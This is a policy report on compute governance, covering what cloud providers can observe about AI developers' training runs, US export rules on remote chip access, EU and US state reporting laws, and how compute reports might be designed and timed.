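# Reporting and verifying how much cloud compute AI developers use

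## What cloud providers can see and regulators cannot

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Developers, the organisations that build such models, often rent these chips instead of buying them. Compute providers, the firms that supply the chips, can see who each customer claims to be, how many chips the customer holds and for how long. Governments lack this information. Some laws impose duties when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation, but a regulator that cannot measure computation itself has to rely on reports to tell who owes those duties, and it needs some reason to believe them.

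### What a training run is

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, by passing a very large body of data through the model in small portions. The arithmetic splits well among many chips, but the chips must exchange results at every step, so they sit close together on fast links, and one slow machine delays all the others. Chips built for this kind of parallel arithmetic are usually called accelerators, and the best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs.

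The AI company Reflection describes one training run in unusual detail in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Initial training of its Beam language model used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 accelerators for 21.9 days. The job used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest mostly as spares. Links inside a rack moved 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip, and slower links joined the racks. The job failed and recovered 103 times, and it typically took about an hour to get back to near full speed.

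Larger runs are common. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators for 54 days, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that the longest runs are still getting longer. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which it sees little economic sense in making them longer.

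According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), developers rent mainly because few of them want to pay up front for a building full of such machines, and because a firm that operates them in bulk can do so more cheaply.

An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, and throughput is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the Nvidia A100 as an example, an older accelerator that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

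No chip sustains its theoretical peak throughput in practice, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a job achieves. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1. Beam achieved 21 per cent in steady running, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts.

Providers usually bill by the accelerator-hour, meaning one accelerator assigned to a customer for one hour, however heavily it is used. For a smaller model, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 accelerator-hours, a cost of €500,000 at an assumed €2 an hour, average utilisation of around 21 per cent, and 5.7 × 10^22 operations in total. At Llama 3.1's utilisation, the same bill would have covered about twice as many operations. An estimate of operations based only on the hours billed can therefore be off by a factor of two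 or more, even though the hours are exact.

### Regulator, provider, developer

The developer knows the most about a training run. It wrote the code, chose the data and model size, and usually calculated the training compute beforehand, because a mistake at this scale is expensive.

A cloud provider knows which customer account is running a job, which machines it uses, how many hours it runs, and how much electricity it consumes. The provider does not normally know what the model is for, and it cannot see what the same customer rents from a competitor.

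The regulator knows what cloud providers and AI developers choose or are obliged to disclose, plus whatever becomes public in other ways. For example, when Epoch AI compared what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on computing for research with the cost of their final training runs, it took the research figures from documents the two companies had issued for their stock-market listings in January 2026. Observing a data centre from outside does not help much. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Total power draw at such a site would not reveal whether one customer was training a very large model or fifty customers were doing ordinary work.

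In June 2026, the think tank CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) reported that the US government lacked visibility into commercial clouds and that providers had no binding obligation to verify customers or share what they knew. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 adds a licence requirement for data centres that provide significant compute to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule controls who may rent compute, but it does not provide a general account of what all customers use.

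The three-party picture fits poorly when a developer owns its data centres or belongs to a company that does, as some of the largest do. Heim and colleagues count such a firm as a compute provider too, so that it cannot escape a rule by calling its use internal. This is sensible, but there is still no middle party with its own owners and its own reasons to keep accurate books.

### What the provider's records contain

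Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies to sort the available data into five layers. For each layer, they asked whether providers already collect the data and whether a customer could get around it.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it, yes |
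| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster power and network data | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, by reshaping the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip-level counters | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some providers do | In part, again probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Training program, dataset, settings | Normally not | The provider cannot check what the customer claims |

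Billing records are the most reliable information a provider has, because it records for itself when a customer starts and stops using its machines. Identity information is much less reliable because most of it comes from the customer, and a shell company with a real bank account can pass a simple check. A provider may therefore be almost certain that somebody used 10,000 accelerators for a month but quite unsure who it was. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers follow the example of banks, which investigate the ultimate owners of high-risk customers. Providers could afford these checks because so few customers rent on this scale.

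*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, illustrates what data from the power, network and chip-level layers look like. It covers a cluster of 504 accelerators on which the Korean developer Upstage trained a model, with SK Telecom as cloud operator. Monitoring software collected about 751 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds. During stable training, the accelerators were busy more than 99 per cent of the time. Their activity dipped briefly about every two hours and thirteen minutes, when the job saved a checkpoint, a copy of its progress from which it could restart. Traffic to the storage system jumped at the same time.

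A customer who wanted to hide that rhythm could save at irregular intervals or fill the gaps with pointless work, but would pay for the wasted hours. This is roughly what a cost in speed means in the table. The expense deters a customer with a tight budget, but perhaps not one with a strong reason to hide.

Operators also use the word "utilisation" for the busy counter, which records only whether a chip has work, not how close it comes to peak throughput, so a chip can be busy 99 per cent of the time while running at a fifth of its peak. A single set of records may also fail to explain a problem. In the Lablup case, the job at one point took more than eight hours to start instead of minutes. The application logs showed a delay, but the storage figures did not show its cause. The companies were cooperating, and they still found the fault only by lining up application, scheduler, network and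 storage records on one timeline. A regulator that collects one or two of these streams from a provider whose customer is not cooperating will probably learn less.

Cloud providers design their services so that they cannot see customers' code and data, because a developer's methods and training data are trade secrets and some providers build competing models. As a result, a provider can determine how much computation a job used and, with some work, what kind of job it was, but not which data went into it or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues think hardware might eventually be able to prove such facts without exposing the code or data.

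All the ratings in the table concern a customer deceiving a provider. A provider that decides to deceive a regulator can alter any of these records, including billing records.

### Usage information and cost information

Cloud providers have two kinds of information that regulators lack. Usage information covers who the customers are, how many accelerators they rent and for how long, how many operations they perform, and on what sort of job. Cost information covers what the provider must spend to meter this activity, check identities, store the records and write the reports, as well as any business it loses because customers dislike the scrutiny. Regulators need usage information to do their job, and cost information to know how much reporting they can reasonably demand and how much to pay providers for it, if anything.

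Economists distinguish two kinds of information gap. In one, called hidden information, the provider knows a fact that the regulator cannot observe. Suppose one provider already stores chip-level counters and could produce the required reports for $1 million a year, while a second would have to install new equipment and spend $4 million. If the regulator reimburses each provider for whatever it says it needs, both can ask for $4 million, and the regulator cannot tell which one actually needs that much.

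Hidden action is anything a provider does, or fails to do, that the regulator cannot observe. Suppose the rules require providers to check whether two accounts share an owner. One provider assigns a trained investigator, and another has a clerk compare the names on two forms. Both report "no common owner found", so the regulator cannot tell from the reports which check was more thorough.

Hidden information and hidden actions can each affect what regulators learn about both usage and costs. A provider may know that a customer has passed a reporting limit and leave this out of its report, which is hidden information about usage. Or it may leave the chip-level counters switched off so that it never finds out, which is a hidden action and is harder to punish because the resulting report contains no lie. Hidden actions can also affect costs, since a provider that expects full repayment has little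 reason to look for a cheaper meter.

Usage is easier to check than cost because it leaves traces in other parties' records, such as electricity bills, chip deliveries and the customer's accounts. Cost records show what the provider spent, which can be much more than it needed to spend.

### Why regulators count compute

Regulators care about harm, but nobody can measure the harm a model will do before it exists. Heim and Koessler explain in three steps how training compute can serve as a proxy. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, its average error in predicting data. Researchers have measured this relation across many models and call the results scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability tends to mean greater risk, both because people can do more harm by misusing the model and because more people come to rely on it. All three relations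 are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy.

Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before the run begins and a provider can check it without seeing the code. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that large computing clusters are hard to conceal and that a few firms dominate chip production, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

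The case against a fixed compute limit is that the link between compute and capability is weakening. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the limit misses models it would once have caught. Developers also now do a great deal of work on a model after its initial training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only initial training, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. The largest addition they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model.

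Beam does not fit that advice. After initial training, Reflection put the model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. This used about 10,500 accelerators for about four weeks, which multiplies out to about 7 million accelerator-hours, against 3.2 million for the initial training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* claims that capabilities were still improving with no sign of a plateau. Accelerator-hours do not measure how many operations the chips performed, however. About four or five accelerators were generating attempts for every one that updated the model, and generating attempts often uses less of each chip's capacity. In *EngGPT2*, utilisation after initial training stayed well below 10 per cent. That project also spent under 2 per cent of its hours on the later stages. The share of time spent on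 later training evidently varies a great deal, and a rule that ignores this work would miss most of the machine time in a case like Beam's.

Heim and Koessler answer the general objection by arguing that a compute limit should serve only as an initial filter. The limit picks out models for closer examination, and tests of their capabilities should then determine which precautions the developer must take. This approach works well for large but harmless models. If the limit stays fixed, more and more of these models will exceed it. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 operations by 2030. The approach works less well for dangerous models below the limit, because the filter never selects them for closer examination. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such limits work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit remain harmless.

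Metering by providers addresses only half of the objection. Providers bill an accelerator-hour of reinforcement learning just as they bill an hour of initial training, so the growth of later work is a reason to count all of a customer's use and not only the first stage. Metering cannot correct for better algorithms, and a regulator would have to lower its limit over time or add tests of capability. Providers also cannot report on training that developers manage to spread over small clusters outside any monitored data centre, which *The Closing Window* treats as a serious possibility.

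## Reporting duties in force and proposed

As of December 2026, most legal duties to report on AI training fall on developers. Compute providers hold the best evidence of how much compute developers use, in their billing records, but have fewer reporting duties. They are mainly subject to US export controls, which require some of them to identify their customers but rarely to tell a government how much compute those customers use.

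### The US rule on remote access

The newest duties on providers grew out of a gap in the controls on chip sales. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. It did not state whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the chips then appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

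The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that gap. The Bureau announced this interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule is binding while the public can still comment, in this case until mid-January 2027, so details may change. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the official term.

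The rule covers advanced chips and the servers that contain them. A supplier needs a licence to ship them if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A restricted company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

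Total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power, is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. An aggregate TPP of 12 million equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

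This threshold depends on how much computing capacity customers can access, not how much they use. If a Chinese company is a data centre's only restricted customer, access to 800 H100s exceeds the threshold from the first day, even if the chips sit idle, while access to 700 stays below it however long the company trains. A provider therefore has to know which chips each customer can access, but it can comply without counting the operations they run.

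The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Europe buys its chips lawfully and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, the Bureau treats that change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by US companies are not exempt. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must notify the recipient of the restriction and keep a record of the notice.

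The rule adds up a customer's access across linked data centres, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by spreading that access among them. Data centres are linked if their networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the text does not settle whether a provider must also combine the access it gives to separate restricted companies. If three unrelated Chinese companies each have 5 million TPP, the provider needs a licence if their access is combined, but not if each company is counted separately. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider keeping the capacity that serves restricted companies separate from the rest.

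The rule also covers compute that benefits a restricted company indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the Bureau's explanation, which includes an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. A start-up in Singapore that rents accelerators in Malaysia and sells its model to a firm in Shanghai could therefore bring its provider within the rule. The provider has no contract with the Shanghai firm and is unlikely to discover the sale by itself, so it has to ask the start-up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that providers may have to amend their contracts to get this information, and that their customers may have to amend contracts with their own customers.

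All of this depends on what a supplier knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must also obtain information about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, its procedures for verifying who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, the Bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

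This presumption is a sensible answer to one kind of hidden action, in which a provider chooses not to find out who owns its customers, because cautious suppliers will stop selling to such a provider. But the presumption covers only ownership and identity, so a provider with good paperwork on its customers can satisfy its supplier without measuring anything about the jobs they run.

### What the Bureau receives

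Under the rule, most of the information goes from the data centre to the chip supplier, which must be able to produce it for the Bureau. The Bureau routinely receives less of it.

The only regular reports come from a separate part of the rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report contains: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Each report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. The Bureau can learn from these reports how many chips an American company has put into a Malaysian data centre, but not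 who rents them or for how long.

A second exclusion requires something closer to a report on customers. No licence is needed if the restricted company uses the compute only for a commercial recommender system, which is software that ranks or suggests products and content to users. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate text, images, software or other new content. According to Legal 500, anyone relying on it must send the Bureau the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed.

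A provider will find it hard to establish that a customer runs "only" one kind of job, because the same accelerators can rank videos in the morning and train a language model at night. The provider has to accept the customer's word or infer the kind of job from its monitoring data. There is also a legal difficulty, because the rule's introduction contradicts its operative text, according to Katten. The introduction states that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

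The Bureau will probably learn more from licence applications than from either kind of report, at least this winter. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that having applied by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume". Jones Day read it as the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale say the Bureau appears to mean this, but add that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. A provider with a Chinese customer at 8 million TPP cannot be quite sure whether it needs a licence.

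An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which could cut off its supply of American chips. The Bureau can also put firms involved in evasion on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. Ordinary penalties under the export-control statute apply too. The civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. If a government tolerates evasion, the Bureau says it will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for that country.

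The Bureau maintains that some of this business was always illegal. It reads the 2023 words "for an entity" as covering chips for a data centre where a restricted company was the sole or main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of total compute. It tells companies that broke this requirement to disclose that voluntarily. Morrison Foerster describe the Bureau's assertions about past deployments as contestable, and Katten recommend talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything. A provider that took the older rule at face value now has to decide whether to report itself, which is a difficulty for a scheme that depends on what providers are willing to disclose.

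### The Remote Access Security Act

The Bureau may lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau's earlier guidance treated selling computational capacity as outside the export regulations, because the seller ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The Bureau then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to change the statute, apparently because it believed the change was necessary.

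The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by late November, and it will lapse unless the Senate does so before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill would extend the export-control statute to remote access through cloud services. The Bureau could write reporting rules under it, but the bill itself would not require any provider to file a report.

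Without the bill, the rule's duties on data centre operators are more open to challenge than its licence requirements for shipping chips, which are ordinary export control. The operators' duties depend on the claim that a data centre "transfers" a chip when it changes who may log in to it.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Another US rule, which the Bureau published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, covers direct sales to China of certain chips below the most powerful. The Bureau considers applications case by case. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The firm that receives the chips must run rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

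According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the rule also requires exporters to give the Bureau the names of intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. This goes further than the November rule, under which customer names normally stay with the data centre and its supplier. But the list shows only who is expected to use the chips, not the hours they use or the operations they run. The Bureau also receives it second-hand, because the exporter must get it from the data centre.

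An independent laboratory must confirm the chips' technical capabilities before export. According to PolicyRisk, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It tests the chips but does not examine the list of users.

### Earlier US attempts

Between 2023 and 2025 the US government tried several times to introduce broader reporting duties, and some of these attempts were much closer to compute accounting than anything now in force.

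Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. Developers would report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second would report each cluster's location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

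In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any transaction in which a foreign customer might train a large model that could aid malicious cyber activity. The report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. The Department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

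The proposal never became a final rule, which left the gap that CNAS described in June 2026. Its duty to report a training run also depended on the provider's knowledge, and a provider that sees only machines and hours may not know that a run is under way. The proposal had no counterpart to the presumption in the November 2026 rule, so a provider that did not look would have had little to report. A trigger based on accelerator-hours would have avoided this problem, because every provider knows what it bills.

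In September 2024, the Bureau proposed, but never adopted, a rule requiring quarterly reports from US companies that were training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies would also have reported clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal links. A cloud provider would have reported its large cluster, and the customer training on it would have reported the model. The Bureau could then have roughly checked whether the model was too large for the cluster.

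The last of these attempts used export controls. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how it would have worked. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and for small quantities. Companies could have applied for a standing authorisation to build data centres abroad if they accepted limits on where they put their chips and reported to the Bureau. A company with the widest authorisation would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

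In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The old rule's exception for small quantities allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year. WilmerHale notes that this is more than twice the new threshold and expects more companies to reach the new one. The comparison is imperfect because the old figure limited purchases in a year, while the new one limits access at any time.

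### Laws that bind developers

The European Union and several US states instead put the duty on whoever trains the model. In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a model is the firm that develops it and places it on the market (a "developer" in this report), not the cloud company.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission has published guidelines for estimating the number of operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources and time used for training, and provide it on request. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026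 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it would cover the kind of work that took most of the machine time in Beam's case. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the Office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk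 from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and is aimed at developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a law that places its duties on developers.

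The state laws use compute differently from the EU's. In the EU, a developer's compute total can trigger a duty to notify the Commission, which can also ask for the total. In California and New York, compute only determines whether the law applies, and the required reports cover safety. A developer that calculates its own total as 9 × 10^25 operations is below both states' thresholds and has no incident reports to file, and its cloud provider has no duty to correct that figure if it is wrong.

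### Who can check a provider's figures

No instrument now in force requires anyone to routinely compare a provider's figures on customer use with independent evidence. The Bureau comes closest, because US export regulations let it demand the records that firms must keep, and it can compare monthly shipment reports with the accounts of the companies that made and received the chips. That comparison would reveal a missing shipment, but to detect a provider that understated a customer's share of the chips, the Bureau would have to examine the provider's own allocation records. For a data centre abroad, this would usually require the host government's cooperation.

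The Commission can test a developer's account of its own training by requesting documents and evaluating the model directly. A cloud provider's billing records would be the obvious check on that account, but the AI Act does not oblige the provider to submit them.

Host countries could fill part of this gap. In November 2026, The Vanguard USA reported an announcement by Malaysia's trade minister that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If Malaysia follows through, its government would hold site totals that did not come from American exporters. A US regulator with access to both these totals and the exporters' figures could at least check that the chips had arrived and were drawing power.

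The table lists the reporting duties and the two lapsed proposals that came closest to compute accounting. "The Bureau" is the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Instrument | Who reports | Trigger | Frequency | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: licence | Chip supplier or data-centre operator, by applying | Access above 12 million aggregate TPP for restricted companies | Before shipment or change of use; existing services need the licence by 17 February 2027 | The Bureau | Export fines and prison terms; loss of access to US chips |
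| November 2026 rule: exclusion for US-owned recipients | Exporter | Advanced chips sent to such recipients in five countries | Monthly | The Bureau | Export penalties |
| November 2026 rule: recommender exclusion | Firm relying on the exclusion | Access above the threshold, for recommender systems only | When relying on the exclusion | The Bureau | Export penalties |
| January 2026 rule on sales to China | Exporter | Licence for certain advanced chips | With each application | The Bureau; an independent laboratory for the chips alone | Refusal of the licence; export penalties |
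| EU AI Act | Developer | More than 10^25 operations | Within two weeks; documents on request | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California law | Developer | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | Incidents within 15 days (imminent danger to life: within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority); regular risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
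| New York law, from January 2027 | Developer | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Incidents within 72 hours | State authorities | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| January 2024 proposal, never adopted | US cloud provider | Foreign customer may be training a large model | Within 15 days | Commerce Department | Never in force |
| September 2024 proposal, never adopted | Developer or cluster owner | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | Quarterly | The Bureau | Never in force |

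## Deciding what a report contains and when it is due

Anyone drafting a reporting requirement has to choose what quantity to report, when the report is due, what fields the form contains and who fills it in. The quantity should be chosen first because it limits the other choices. For example, when a customer signs a contract, a provider can state how many chips the customer will have but can only forecast how many operations those chips will perform.

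### Capacity, operations or throughput

Capacity is the computing power a customer could use at a given moment, measured as the number of accelerators it has access to, weighted by their speed. The provider knows this figure before the customer runs anything, and the customer cannot lower it by disguising a job. But capacity does not account for how long the customer has the accelerators, so 5,000 held for a weekend count the same as 5,000 held for a year. That makes it suitable for the November 2026 US rule on remote access, which governs whether a supplier may ship chips, but not for a rule about large models.

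Laws about large models mostly use total operations, which the provider has to estimate by one of two methods that Heim and colleagues describe. A theoretical estimate multiplies the chips' peak throughput by the hours billed and an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate starts from measurements, such as the counters on the chips. Both cover everything the customer did, not just one training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), the fullest early proposal for such reports, estimates that a developer's total is two to four times the operations in the training run itself, because developers try many versions before the final one. On that estimate, a customer whose total has just reached 10^26 has trained nothing larger than about 5 × 10^25.

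Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate throughput as well as total compute, because a developer can keep each provider's total low by moving between providers. For example, a developer could train a model on 40,000 rented H100s for 30 days at each of three providers, transferring the partly trained model each time. At 40 per cent utilisation, each provider would count about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, below a threshold of 10^26, although training took 1.2 × 10^26 in total. If the developer stayed with one provider, the reported totals would still fall below the threshold if the count restarted every month.

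A customer that sustains 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in 90 days. The developer in the example runs at 1.6 × 10^19, so if providers had to report any customer above the lower rate, all three would report the developer, the first within days.

A rate alone has the opposite weakness, because a developer can stay below it and run for longer. A developer with 11,000 H100s runs at only a third of that rate and still reaches 10^26 in just under nine months, which is about as long as Epoch AI expects the longest runs to last by 2027. A sound reporting form therefore includes both the total and the rate. Neither figure helps much if a developer splits its run among many providers at once, since that lowers both figures at each provider, and only someone who can add up the reports will notice.

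### Converting chips into operations

Converting between capacity thresholds and operation thresholds takes only a few steps, because a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak throughput times the bit length.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It therefore takes about 760 H100s to exceed the November rule's threshold of 12 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year.

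A customer exactly at the US licensing threshold would need a little over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. The export rule covers much smaller customers than the safety laws do, and a regulator cannot use reports made for one in place of reports made for the other.

A chip count is a poor unit by itself because chips differ so much. By National Law Review's figures, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s also exceed 12 million TPP, as do 223 B300s, or four full racks of them. The number of operations depends on bit length too. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Its TPP is the same for both, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, but a developer that trains in 8-bit numbers gets twice as many operations. If utilisation held at 40 per cent, the 758 H100s would pass 10^25 operations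 in a little over six months of 8-bit training.

An unstated assumption about peak throughput can distort the answer just as badly. Heim and colleagues write that a training run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, but they do not state the peak they used. The number of chips is the total divided by the peak, the utilisation and the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, this gives about 38,000 chips. A figure of 60,000 would imply a peak of about 630 trillion.

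| Assumed peak (trillion operations per second) | What it corresponds to | H100s needed for 10^26 in 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 630 | Implied by the figure in Heim and colleagues | 60,000 |
| 989 | 16-bit numbers, counting only operations the chip really performs | 38,000 |
| 1,979 | 8-bit numbers; also Nvidia's advertised 16-bit figure for data in which half the numbers are zeros | 19,000 |

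Two of the same researchers used the middle figure in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the US export-control bureau. It gives 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation, which fits a peak of 989 trillion operations per second almost exactly. If careful specialists can differ this much over one widely used chip, providers asked to report only a number of operations will differ too, and some will pick whichever peak keeps a good customer under the threshold. The regulator can prevent this by publishing one table of peaks and asking for the chip model and the hours, so that anyone can redo the calculation. This doesn't remove errors in utilisation, which have to be addressed through metering.

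### Before, during or after the run

A report before access gives a regulator the most time to act. The January 2026 rule from BIS, the US export-control bureau, uses this timing for its list of remote users. For very large training runs, providers could report early without much trouble. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider. They estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million, assuming $5 per accelerator-hour. That is about 70 million hours, which a developer would have to buy deliberately. But an early report describes a plan, and the developer may rent more later, abandon the project or use the chips for something else.

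Reports during the run deal with customers whose use grows. Egan and Heim propose that providers count chip-hours continuously and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a provider has not verified a customer's identity by the time the customer reaches the threshold, it would have to cut off the customer's access. The November rule has a different mid-course trigger, a change in the use of chips already installed, as National Law Review notes. It covers a customer that a Chinese company acquires during a contract, provided somebody tells the operator about the acquisition.

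A report filed after a training run is the easiest to check because it contains facts instead of forecasts. It comes too late to stop the run, but it can show that an earlier forecast was wrong, and a developer that expects this comparison has a reason to forecast honestly.

How often providers report should depend on how long training runs last. Heim and Egan suggest that providers report the compute contracted to each region every six months. This is enough to spot a trend, such as a sudden rise in small rentals by Chinese companies, but the 60-day run in their example could begin and end between two reports. Even a monthly report can be too slow. In the same example, the customer passes 80 per cent of the threshold on day 48, 12 days before the run ends. If the provider waits for the end of the month and then takes two weeks to prepare its figures, the regulator may not find out until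 the model is finished. Providers should therefore have a separate deadline, of a few days at most, for warning the regulator that a customer is approaching the threshold. They can supply background information in routine monthly reports.

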